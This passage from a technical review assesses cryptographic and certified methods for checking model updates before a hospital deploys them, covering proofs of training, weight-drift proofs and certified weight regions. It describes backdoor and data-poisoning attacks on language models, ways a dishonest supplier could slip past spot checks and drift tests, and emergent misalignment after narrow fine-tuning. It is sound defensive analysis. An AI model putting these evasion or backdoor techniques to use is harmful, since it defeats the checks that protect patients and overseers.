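Jin and colleagues tested the system on models with up to 14 billion weights. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, with blocks of four layers and eight steps, keeping the record made training 21% slower and used 146 GB of storage per 2,048 training samples. At that rate, one pass over the hospital's 40,000 records would require about 2.9 TB. The enclave took 48 seconds to check one block, and several enclaves could share the work.

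Sampling has the same weakness here as in Berghoff's scheme. With these blocks, an attacker who changes a tenth of the weights at a single step affects only one block, so a client who checks half of all blocks catches the change half the time. Jin and colleagues reply that the provider can't know which blocks the client will pick, and that being caught once would destroy its reputation. This is a fair point about deterring a provider that wants to stay in business, but it is less useful for a gate, which has to stop the first bad update. If the hospital has a 5% chance of catching each bad update, it would have to receive about 14 of them to have a better than even chance of catching at least one.

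AFTUNE also uses a tolerance, and Jin and colleagues measured how far an attacker could exploit it. They trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Planting a backdoor by editing the weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, so the check had a wide margin against the attacks they tried. It lost that margin when they used the same method to check a deployed model's answers, because changing the numbers passed between layers by as little as the rounding differences could alter an answer. They needed 32-bit arithmetic to fix this.

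A second recent system, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), does its spot checks during training. A checking program runs beside the trainer's software, writes a signed record of every step, and immediately repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, so the person who later receives the record doesn't have to repeat any training. Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of directions and hashes the much smaller matrix that results. On a model with 2 billion weights, the system made training at most 19% slower and raised memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma have opened a public leaderboard for training runs certified this way.

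If a verifier checks a random 1% of training steps, a single false step escapes detection 99% of the time, and the chance of catching at least one reaches 99% only when the trainer falsifies 459 steps. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when an attacker substitutes as much false data as published poisoning attacks use. However, they spread the false data evenly over the run, and an attacker would prefer to concentrate it in a few steps.

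The biggest weakness is the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that this stops the trainer from extracting its secrets or altering it. This technique, white-box cryptography, has a poor track record. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi broke the 2003 design they cite as its source in 2004. In their formal security argument, Liu and Sharma instead assume a cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly, but they measured the speed of the scrambled version. A hospital could reasonably rely on the training record this scheme produces if it fears a careless supplier, but if it fears a determined and dishonest one, it would be safer waiting for the cryptographic version or asking for the program to run in attested hardware.

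### From VeriDL to zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptographic proofs can let a verifier check every training step without rerunning any of them, and a zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights and data secret. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

*VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021) reduces the computation needed by proving much less. The data's owner signs the training data, and the company that trains the model proves the average error $E_1$ at the end of training and the error $E_2$ after one more round. The verifier accepts if $|E_1 - E_2| \le \theta$ for some small $\theta$, taking this as a sign that the model has stopped improving. This works against a cloud provider that halts training early to save money, the main threat the scheme was designed for. It provides little evidence of where the model came from, because a model that started from quite different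 weights can also stop improving.

VeriDL also doesn't fully hide the data from the verifier. Instead of a patient's age $x$, the verifier receives $g^x$ for a publicly known $g$. It can recover $x$ by computing $g^x$ for every plausible age and finding the match.

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Garg and colleagues formulated the full idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023 and measured which parts of training take the most work to prove. Their experiments used simple models such as logistic regression. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to deep networks with a system called Kaizen, which combines the proofs of successive steps into one short proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, a small image model by current standards. At that rate,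 proving a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days.

### Proving LoRA fine-tuning

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights frozen. (Later work also cites the system as VeriLoRA.) For each training step, the supplier proves three computations:

1. In the forward pass, the model processed the training text correctly and arrived at the stated error.
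2. In the backward pass, the supplier correctly computed the gradients, which are the directions in which to adjust the adapter's numbers to reduce that error.
3. In the weight update, each adapter matrix moved by the learning rate $\eta$ times its gradient, for example $A^{t+1} = A^t - \eta\, \partial \mathcal{L}^t / \partial A^t$, where $\mathcal{L}^t$ is the error at step $t$.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication, and a matrix product is much easier to check than to compute. Suppose someone claims that $C = AB$ for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Computing $AB$ the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can draw a random vector $r$ and compare $Cr$ with $A(Br)$, which takes about 50 million multiplications. If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Liao and colleagues use the sumcheck protocol, which applies a similar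 idea to matrices that the verifier holds only as commitments. The protocol turns each matrix into a polynomial and compares the polynomials at a random point.

Some functions in a language model don't reduce to additions and multiplications. One is softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. For these, the supplier proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs. It first merges each pair into a single number. Call the supplier's secret numbers $s_i$ and the table's entries $t_j$, and let $m_j$ count how often the supplier used entry $j$. The verifier picks a random $\beta$, and the supplier proves that

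$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}.$$

If the supplier used a pair that isn't in the table, the two sides are different functions of $\beta$ and are equal at very few points. The arithmetic takes place in a number system with about $2^{254}$ elements, so the chance that $\beta$ is one of those points is negligible. In practice the supplier derives $\beta$ by hashing its earlier commitments, so the verifier doesn't have to take part. The commitments rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve.

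Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on a single A100 GPU. These are the costs of one training step on one training sample, for the models with the shortest and longest proving times:

| | LLaMA-3.2 3B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the proof | 122 s | 249 s |
| Producing the commitments | 156 s | 554 s |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |
| Checking the proof | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |

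zkLoRA gives no separate figure for the size of the proof. Checking is quick, but a real update has many samples. If time and storage simply added up across samples, proving one pass over the hospital's 40,000 records would take about four months for the smaller model and a year for the larger one. The smaller model's commitments would fill about 5.4 TB, and checking its proofs would take about 21 hours. The supplier can prove each step separately, so several GPUs could share the work. The supplier may also be able to reuse its commitments to the frozen weights. Unlike Kaizen, zkLoRA doesn't combine the proofs of different steps.

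The hospital should also check what the proof covers. Liao and colleagues' proof covers plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning of language models uses a more elaborate rule that keeps running averages of past gradients. They place the adapter on only one kind of weight matrix. They also take the adapter's random starting values as given, so the hospital still has to make sure the supplier drew them fairly.

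A proof of this kind shows that the supplier computed certain formulas, but those formulas may be wrong. In a transformer, each layer's result is added to its input, and this direct path contributes its own term to the gradient. The gradient formula that Liao and colleagues print for this part of the model omits that term. Their software may well include it, but if it doesn't, a valid proof would certify incorrect gradients. Before accepting such proofs, the hospital should have someone compare the proof system's formulas with those in ordinary training software.

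### Proving the result instead of the training

In the system Liang and colleagues described in October 2026, the supplier proves how well a model scores on a test, without proving how it was trained. The supplier commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the supplier proves the committed model's score on them. Proving time therefore doesn't depend on how long training took. They report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion, with checking in under half a second. These times cover the main operations measured separately, so a complete audit could take longer.

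This system makes a test result trustworthy when the hospital can't see the model, but it doesn't establish where the weights came from, despite the phrase "proof of training" in its title. It would be useful if the supplier insisted on keeping its weights secret, but random test texts are as unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger here as in any other test. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, so the hospital would have to run that copy or check separately that the original behaves the same way.

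### Poisoned training data

A perfect proof of training shows only that the supplier used the data it committed to. If those data plant a backdoor, the backdoored model will still pass the check. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor with about 250 documents in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Someone who inspected a random sample of the training data would probably miss so few documents. Berghoff notes that checking all the data by hand is usually unrealistic, and in 2020 he judged that automatic methods weren't yet reliable against sophisticated attacks.

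Zero-knowledge proofs make inspection harder still, because the hospital sees only a commitment to the data. The hospital could supply the training records itself and publish their hash before training starts, as the client does in AFTUNE. If the supplier's data must stay secret, an independent inspector could examine it and sign the commitment that appears in the proof. The hospital would then know that the supplier trained on the records the inspector saw, but would rely on the inspector to have caught any poisoned data.

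## Proofs of limited weight change

A proof of training takes a lot of computation because it covers every step that led to the candidate. Another kind of proof needs less because it shows only that the candidate's weights $W^*$ differ from the incumbent's weights $W_0$ by no more than an agreed amount. This difference, $\Delta = W^* - W_0$, is the drift.

If the hospital holds both sets of weights, it needs no proof because it can subtract one from the other and measure the drift directly. Cryptography becomes useful when the supplier keeps the candidate's weights secret, for instance because it runs the model on its own servers. Shang and colleagues call the goal in this case fine-tuning integrity and their proofs Succinct Model Difference Proofs. "Succinct" means that a proof stays small and quick to check even if the model is very large.

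The maker of the approved model publishes a commitment to $W_0$, and the supplier publishes one to $W^*$. The hospital sets a limit, and the supplier proves that the drift between the two committed models obeys it. Since the proof refers to the published commitment, the supplier can't measure the drift from some other, more convenient model. The hospital can choose among three limits for each weight matrix:

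- A norm limit caps the overall size of the drift, $\|\Delta\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij}^2} \le \epsilon$. This measure is the Frobenius norm.
- A rank limit requires the drift to be a sum of at most $r$ simple products, $\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_k b_k^{\top}$, where each $a_k$ and $b_k$ is a single column of numbers. A rank-8 LoRA adapter produces a drift of this form with $r = 8$.
- A sparsity limit allows at most $k$ weights to change.

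A sparse update can change the few weights it touches by any amount, and a low-rank update can change every weight in the matrix by a lot. An earlier version of the paper therefore lets the hospital apply several limits to the same matrix.

### Testing the norm with random signs

Proving the norm directly requires a multiplication for every weight inside the proof. Shang and colleagues replace it with a random test:

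1. After both commitments are public, the protocol draws $m$ random vectors $r_1, \dots, r_m$, whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
2. For each vector, the supplier adds up all the entries of the drift with those signs, $z_i = \langle r_i, \mathrm{vec}(\Delta) \rangle$, and commits to the result, which is called a projection.
3. The supplier proves in zero knowledge that it computed each $z_i$ correctly from the committed weights, and that $|z_i| \le \tau$, where $\tau = \epsilon\sqrt{2\ln(2m/\delta)}$.
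4. The hospital accepts if every proof is valid.

With $m = 100$ projections and an error probability of $\delta = 0.01$, the threshold $\tau$ is about $4.45\epsilon$. If the norm of an honest supplier's drift is at most $\epsilon$, each projection exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\delta/m$, so the supplier passes all 100 checks at least 99% of the time.

The test is not sound, however. According to the paper's theorem, a supplier that passes has a drift of at most $1.47\epsilon$, with 99% confidence. But a supplier that changes a single weight by $4\epsilon$ passes every time. Each projection then has only one nonzero term, so it is exactly $4\epsilon$ or $-4\epsilon$, which is below the threshold. More projections don't help, because the threshold rises with $m$.

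The mistake is in how the proof uses a standard inequality for random signs:

$$\Pr\left[|z_i| > t\right] \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\|\Delta\|_F^2}\right).$$

This inequality limits how often a projection is large, which is the guarantee an honest supplier needs. To catch a dishonest supplier, the hospital needs the opposite guarantee, that a large drift often produces a large projection. The paper's proof relies on the inequality for this too, but the inequality doesn't establish it.

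Shang and colleagues' software probably checks something other than what their paper describes, although its results seem to support the theorem. With $m = 40$ and $\delta = 0.005$, the software rejected 498 of 500 updates of norm $1.5\epsilon$ spread evenly over the matrix. For those settings, the formula gives a threshold of about $4.40\epsilon$, which a spread-out drift of $1.5\epsilon$ would exceed in only about 13% of tests. No other threshold on 40 projections could reject nearly all of these updates and still pass 500 out of 500 spread-out updates of norm $0.8\epsilon$, the size used in the paper's scaling tests.

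One way to repair the protocol is to keep the test but claim a weaker bound. With $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the Paley–Zygmund inequality implies that any drift above about $5.6\epsilon$ fails the test at least 99% of the time. A better option is to have the supplier prove a limit on the average of the squares, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i^2$, whose expected value is $\|\Delta\|_F^2$. For the single changed weight, this average is $16\epsilon^2$ in every test, so the hospital would always detect the change. With 100 projections, the average is typically within 14% of the true squared norm.

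Either version also has to prevent retries. The prototype, like zkLoRA, derives its random values by hashing the supplier's earlier messages. A supplier whose update has a 1% chance of passing could therefore commit to the same weights 300 times, with fresh secret values each time, and have a 95% chance of passing at least once. The hospital would see only the successful attempt. To prevent this, the hospital should draw the vectors itself after it receives the commitment.

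The first version of the paper had a second fault, which made the test reject updates that obeyed the limit. That version limited the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For example, a drift equal to $\epsilon$ times the $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ identity matrix obeyed the limit because it stretches every vector by a factor of exactly $\epsilon$. But its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is $\sqrt{4{,}096\,\epsilon^2} = 64\epsilon$. The projections depend on the Frobenius norm, so they would typically be many times the threshold, and the test would almost certainly reject the update. Shang and colleagues fixed this by limiting the Frobenius norm instead.

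The first version also advises setting $\epsilon$ at two to three times the norm seen in legitimate trial runs. With a threshold of $4.45\epsilon$, a supplier that changed only one weight could then pass with 9 to 13 times the norm of an honest update.

### Low rank and the problem of rounding

For a rank limit, the supplier turns each weight matrix into a polynomial in two variables, $P_W(X,Y) = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} X^i Y^j$. If the drift has rank at most $r$, the difference between the two polynomials splits into $r$ products, each of a polynomial in $X$ and a polynomial in $Y$. The supplier commits to these polynomials, $f_k$ and $g_k$, as well as to the two weight polynomials. The hospital then picks a random point $(x,y)$, the supplier reveals the value of every committed polynomial there, and the hospital checks that

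$$P_{W^*}(x,y) - P_{W_0}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(x)\, g_k(y).$$

If the drift has a higher rank, the two sides are different polynomials, whatever $f_k$ and $g_k$ the supplier chose. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the polynomials have degree at most 8,190, and the arithmetic uses a number system with about $2^{256}$ elements. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at a random point with probability below $2^{-243}$, so this protocol is sound, unlike the norm protocol. It is slightly less private than Shang and colleagues claim, because a hospital that guessed the supplier's weights could use the revealed values to confirm the guess.

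The difficulty is completeness. The equation has to hold exactly, and software that merges a LoRA adapter into a model rounds every weight of the result. A small example shows what rounding does to rank. Suppose the original weights are whole numbers, the adapter adds the rank-1 matrix on the left, and the software rounds the merged weights to whole numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

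The matrix on the left has rank 1 because its second row is twice the first. The matrix on the right, which is the drift after rounding, has rank 2 because neither row is a multiple of the other. Rounding has the same effect in a real model. In bfloat16, neighbouring values near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart, so an adapter's change of 0.0002 to such a weight may vanish while a slightly larger one becomes 0.0005. The merged model's drift is the low-rank change plus millions of irregular rounding errors. It generally has full or nearly full rank, so an honest supplier with a rank-8 adapter would fail a rank-8 check.

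Shang and colleagues tested their protocol on a LoRA update and found that every changed matrix had an "effective rank" of exactly 8. Effective rank usually excludes very small components, such as those that rounding adds, but these components still affect whether an exact polynomial equation holds. The researchers list updates that mix number formats as future work.

A supplier could instead prove that the candidate equals the incumbent plus a low-rank change plus errors of at most half a rounding step. This requires a proof about each of the 16.8 million weights, which loses most of the saving. It also leaves some room for abuse, because for weights near 0.1, errors of that size could together have a norm of 1.0. The simplest solution is for the supplier to deliver the adapter separately instead of merging it. The hospital can then read the adapter's rank from the shapes of its two matrices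 and use the base model's hash to check that the base model is unchanged.

Merging also makes it hard to track rank over several updates. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which researchers merge a rank-32 adapter into a model and then train a second rank-32 adapter on the result. Each update stays within a rank limit of 32, but the total change can have rank 64. After 128 such updates, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could have changed in any way.

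### Counting changed weights

For a sparsity limit, the supplier commits to a list $u$ with a 1 for each changed weight and a 0 for each unchanged one, and to the claimed changes $\Delta'$. It proves in zero knowledge that $u$ contains at most $k$ ones and that $\Delta'$ is zero wherever $u$ is zero. To show that it has declared every change, it also proves that

$$\langle r, W^* \rangle - \langle r, W_0 \rangle = \langle r, \Delta' \rangle$$

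for a random vector $r$. Its entries come from the same huge number system instead of being just $+1$ or $-1$. If the supplier has left even one change out of $\Delta'$, the equation holds with probability $1/q$, where $q$ is the size of the number system. This check is sound even for a single undeclared change, which the norm protocol handles worst.

Rounding causes less trouble here, as long as the training software leaves the other weights exactly as they were. But if the supplier converts the whole model to another number format, nearly every weight changes slightly and the candidate exceeds the limit.

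### Reported sizes and times

Shang and colleagues measured each protocol on single weight matrices. Proof size and checking time stayed almost constant as the matrices grew from 1,024 to 8,192 rows and columns, while proving time rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

| Limit | Proof size | Checking time | Proving time, 4,096 rows and columns | Proving time, 8,192 rows and columns |
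|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, 40 projections | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s | 78.5 s |
| Rank 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s | 115.2 s |
| 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s | 198.7 s |

The norm protocol was compared with Groth16, a general-purpose system that can prove the result of almost any computation. Groth16's proof was only 192 bytes, but producing it for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns took about 11 hours.

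Shang and colleagues also certified a whole model, the 124-million-weight GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA. The policy limited changes to rank 8 in 48 attention matrices, to a norm of 3.0 in 24 feedforward matrices, and to 200 weights in the table of word embeddings. The proofs took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. They took up 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the weight changes themselves. When they tightened the rank limit to 4, every attention layer correctly failed.

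In this test, the layers without adapters had drifted by 0.3 to 2.9 in norm, which is puzzling because LoRA normally leaves such layers frozen. If they had been frozen, comparing layer hashes would have been enough.

The timings are also less informative than they look, because the prototype simulates part of the cryptography. Its polynomial commitments imitate only the interface of KZG, a widely used scheme. Checking one real KZG commitment typically takes around a millisecond, so the 0.02 milliseconds for a rank proof can't include such a check. KZG also requires a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret values and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

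The 0.39-millisecond figure for the norm protocol has a similar problem. As the protocol is described, the hospital has to reconstruct all the random vectors to check the proofs. For 40 vectors and 16.8 million weights, it would have to generate 671 million signs, which no ordinary computer could do in that time. The first version of the paper reported that a proof for a 7-billion-weight model took 8.2 minutes to produce on one GPU. The newer version reports GPT-2 instead, so the 8.2-minute figure is not a sound basis for planning a deployment.

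### The argument that structure is necessary

Shang and colleagues also claim that small proofs are possible only for drift with special structure. According to their theorem, a proof that at most $t$ of $n$ weights have changed, where $t$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, must grow in proportion to $n$ if its soundness rests on probability alone, without assumptions about the attacker's computing power.

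In the argument, Alice holds the old weights and Bob holds the new ones, and they want to know whether the two sets differ in at most $t$ places or at least $3t$. Alice produces a proof and sends it to Bob, who checks it. A short proof would let them settle the question with a short message, which Shang and colleagues say is impossible.

However, Alice can't produce the proof, because the prover needs both models and she has only one. The theorem also leaves out the commitments, so it is unclear what the verifier checks the proof against. If the verifier has both models, it can count the changed weights itself without a proof.

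The supposedly impossible task is also easy if Alice and Bob accept a small chance of error, which the theorem allows. Suppose $t$ is 10% of the weights. Alice sends Bob her weights at 100 random positions. Bob should find about 10 differences if the models are close and 30 or more if they are far apart. If he uses 20 as the cutoff, he will be wrong less than 2% of the time. The message barely grows with the size of the model.

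The theorem's proof therefore fails, and the practical claim looks doubtful too. The Groth16 proof in Shang and colleagues' own comparison was tiny even though it made no use of the drift's structure, but it relies on computational assumptions. If a hospital accepts such assumptions, as it does whenever it checks a digital signature, the drift's structure mainly affects how long the proof takes to produce.

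### Norm checks in federated learning

Zero-knowledge proofs of limited weight change first appeared in federated learning, before fine-tuning integrity. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. The server adds the updates together using secure aggregation, which hides each individual update. This protects privacy but also lets a malicious device submit an update large enough to outweigh all the others.

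*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) requires each device to prove that its hidden update is within a norm limit. The device commits to every weight change $w_j$ and its square, proves that each square is correct, and then proves that the squares add up to less than $B^2$, where $B$ is the limit. Unlike the test with random signs, this checks the norm itself, so a device can't pass by concentrating the change in one weight. The device must also prove that each $w_j$ is small, because the arithmetic starts again from zero after a very large number. Otherwise, a cheating device could choose a change so large that its square wrapped round to a small value.

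The exact method takes far more computation per weight. For 8,192 weights, the simpler proof that each change lies within a range took 5.5 seconds to produce and 0.57 seconds to check, and was about 1 MB in size. At that rate, it would take about three hours to produce a proof for a single matrix with 16.8 million weights. The system also has a faster option for the range limit, in which the server checks a random selection of weights after the device has committed to all of them. A device that breaks the limit on only a few weights will probably go undetected.

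*EIFFeL* (2021) lets the server enforce any check on the hidden updates and exclude those that fail. With 100 devices, 10% of them malicious, the system trained a model to recognise handwritten digits as accurately as it would have without an attack, taking 2.4 seconds per round. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) reduced the work by checking the products of each update with public random vectors, the same basic idea as Shang and colleagues' norm protocol.

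Lycklama and colleagues also tested norm limits against attackers. Without a limit, a single malicious device could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100, depending on the model. A suitable limit stopped this attack. It also prevented a malicious device that took part in every round from making the model misread a common kind of image, such as an ordinary handwritten 7.

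The limit did not stop the same persistent device from attacking rare images. For example, the device could teach the model to read a European-style 7, which has a bar through it, as a 1. This attack succeeded half the time after 75 rounds, and a similar attack on a model that classifies photographs took 500 rounds. Honest devices seldom have such images, so their updates don't correct the error. The device could also attack common images by adding an artificial pattern that made them effectively rare. Many backdoor triggers work this way.

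This result is more worrying for the hospital than for a federated system. In a federated system, a norm limit helps mainly because honest devices contribute most of each round's change and outweigh the attacker. The hospital's supplier writes the whole update, so no honest contributions offset it, and a limit loose enough to allow a useful change may well allow a harmful one too.

### Small drift and large changes in behaviour

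Shang and colleagues don't claim that their proofs guarantee good behaviour. They note that limiting the change in a model's weights also limits the change in its output if the model has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the output can change as the weights change. A weight change of norm $\epsilon$ then changes the output by at most $L\epsilon$. For deep networks, the calculable bounds on $L$ are usually too large to be useful, because each layer can amplify the changes from the layers before it. If each of 12 layers could double a disturbance, the bound would grow by a factor of 4,096.

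A rank limit is no better at restraining behaviour, because even a rank-1 drift can, in principle, make a model give a chosen answer only when a trigger is present. Such a drift, $ab^{\top}$, adds $a\,(b^{\top}x)$ to a layer's output for an input $x$. A dishonest supplier can choose $b$ so that $b^{\top}x$ is large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise, and choose $a$ to push the model towards the answer the supplier wants.

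Harm can also come from a low-rank update that nobody designed as a backdoor. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow field starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work by Turner and colleagues that produced this effect with a rank-1 adapter. To reproduce it, Rao and colleagues trained a single rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice, then asked the resulting model eight harmless questions 50 times each. The share of answers that another language model judged coherent but harmful rose sharply. The update would have passed a rank limit of 1, the strictest that allows any change, but a norm limit might have stopped it because the adapter used a large scaling factor, 256.

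The effect was fragile. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove it, and further bad advice didn't bring it back. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, they could make the model misbehave again. They conclude that earlier work may have overstated how robust emergent misalignment is, but they don't claim that it is absent. For the hospital, this one demonstration shows that low rank doesn't guarantee narrow effects, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary updates go wrong in this way.

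In the same experiments, Rao and colleagues tracked the direction in which the adapter's weights moved during training, looking for the turn that Turner and colleagues had seen when behaviour changed. They found no consistent link between the two. They also ran a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. It gave little sign of a problem, because the model had mostly changed how it answered harmless requests. A hospital that relied on a drift limit and a standard safety test could have missed the fault with both. A limit on weight changes guarantees a behaviour only if it keeps the weights within a region where the model provably retains that behaviour.

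## Regions of weights certified to keep a behaviour

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute such a region around the approved model before anyone proposes an update. The gate then only has to check that a candidate's weights lie inside the region. This check doesn't depend on how the supplier trained the candidate, and the hospital doesn't have to test the required behaviour again. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest medical devices as one use, because US Food and Drug Administration guidance allows planned updates if the maker can show in advance that they are safe.

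### Locally invariant domains

The requirement takes the form of a score $\phi(W, x, y)$ for a model with weights $W$ on a case with input $x$ and correct answer $y$. Lower is better. For the triage model, the score could be 1 for a wrong urgency level and 0 for a right one. A region $T$ is a locally invariant domain if it is connected, contains the incumbent's weights, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(W, x, y)\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } W \in T,$$

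where the average runs over the whole population of cases. Here $\delta$ is the largest tolerable average score, not an error probability. It would be 0.08 if the hospital wanted at least 92% accuracy.

An update procedure is $\delta$-safe if every model it could produce, from any training data, meets the same limit. Any training method becomes $\delta$-safe if a final step, called a projection, moves its result to a point in $T$, normally the nearest one. Projection is simple for the regions that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, which are boxes that give each weight its own interval. If a weight's interval runs from 1.8 to 2.2 and training moves the weight to 2.5, the projection sets it to 2.2. Projecting only at the end could undo much of what the candidate learned, so they project throughout training.

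If the current weights satisfy the requirement, even a region containing only those weights meets the definition, but it allows no updates. The aim is therefore to find a large region.

The guarantee covers an average, so the hospital should set a separate requirement for stroke patients and accept only weights that lie in both regions. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs outside the population, so a dishonest supplier could still search the box for weights that respond to a trigger phrase that appears in no real patient's notes.

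### Interval bound propagation

A box contains too many models to test one by one, so interval bound propagation calculates a range that contains the output of every model in the box.

A single neuron with weights $(2, -1)$ and input $(1, 1)$ outputs $2 - 1 = 1$, and a positive output means "urgent". If each weight may change by up to 0.2, the first term lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the second between −1.2 and −0.8. The output then lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so every model in this range makes the same decision. If each weight may change by up to 0.5, the terms range from 1.5 to 2.5 and from −1.5 to −0.5. The output can then be as low as 0, so the method can't certify a positive decision.

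In a larger network, each layer's output ranges become the next layer's input ranges. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model once. At the end, the method compares the lowest possible score for the correct answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the correct answer still scores highest, every model in the box gets that case right. The share of cases that pass is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model in the box.

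The ranges become too wide as networks get deeper, partly because interval bound propagation does not track how values are related. Suppose a neuron's output $h$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, two neurons in the next layer copy it, and a third neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always $h - h = 0$, but the method treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4.

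Uncertainty also multiplies from layer to layer. A neuron that adds 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1 turns an uncertainty of 0.01 in each input into 0.1, and after three such layers the uncertainty would be 10. In a real network, many of these changes would cancel. The box must allow only tiny changes in the early layers to keep the final range useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can be effectively frozen in a deep network.

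### Searching for a large region

The search tries to make the box as large as possible while its worst-case average score stays within the limit. Let $\alpha$ stand for the ends of all the intervals, $|T(\alpha)|$ for the size of the box and $\bar\phi(\alpha)$ for the bound on its average score. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine these in one expression:

$$L(\alpha, \lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\left(\delta - \bar\phi(\alpha)\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

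The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily breaking the limit is penalised. A primal-dual search alternates between adjusting the intervals to increase $L$ and updating $\lambda$, which it raises if the box breaks the limit and lowers if the box is within it. Accuracy changes in jumps, so this kind of search can't optimise it directly and instead uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

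The printed formulas for these steps have their signs reversed. Followed literally, they would make $L$ smaller and lower the penalty whenever the box broke the limit. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since the researchers used an existing optimisation library. It doesn't threaten the guarantee, because they calculate the final certificate after the search, from the finished box's worst-case accuracy. A bad search can waste time or produce a small box, but it can't make a bad box pass this check.

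A large box may still leave little room to learn the next task. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for the next task appeared early. Later steps mainly widened the intervals of weights that hardly mattered and tightly restricted the weights the next task needed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes as the box grows, certify each one and choose among them during later training.

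Knowing what the next update is for helps much more. In a test on handwritten digits, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used a sample of that task to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze, accuracy rose to about 73%, although it varied widely between runs. Without a sample, the best result was about 39%. A supplier that knows it wants to improve chest-pain decisions should provide some examples of them before anyone computes the region.

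### The sample behind the certificate

The final certificate applies only to the cases used to compute it. Extending it to all patients requires Hoeffding's bound, which has a margin of about 1.5 points for 10,000 random cases. The margin doesn't grow with the number of models in the box, because each case contributes a single worst-case score for the whole box.

This reasoning holds only if the box is chosen before the cases are drawn. The search adjusts two numbers for every weight until the box passes on its own sample, so the box can overfit that sample, as a model can overfit its training data. Its worst-case accuracy on new patients may be lower.

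Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for data held out from training, but their published algorithm trains the model and grows the region on the same sample, and they describe no separate sample for the final certificate. Their reported guarantees are therefore proven only for the cases they used. Growing the region on one set of cases and certifying it on another would fix this.

Choosing among several boxes also requires a wider margin, because all their certificates must hold at once. With the language experiments' settings, each search would save about 35 boxes, which would raise the margin on 10,000 cases from 1.5 points to 2.0. The margin matters more in a variant that keeps some old data and recomputes the region from 200 cases per earlier task, where it would be about 11 points.

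### Results on images and text

The closest earlier method, InterContiNet (2022), also gives each weight an interval. It starts with a large box of weights and shrinks it until the accuracy is acceptable. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the box often collapses to almost nothing, and the method needs step sizes ranging from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$.

They compared the two methods on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs that a small network learns one after another. In the easiest version, where the network is given the pair each image comes from, every method designed to prevent forgetting did well. In the two harder versions, the network had to identify any digit learned so far or tell odd digits from even ones, and accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The new method stayed competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, and its boxes left more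 room to learn than InterContiNet's. It took 43 seconds to learn two tasks, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 15 to 20 for the methods without guarantees.

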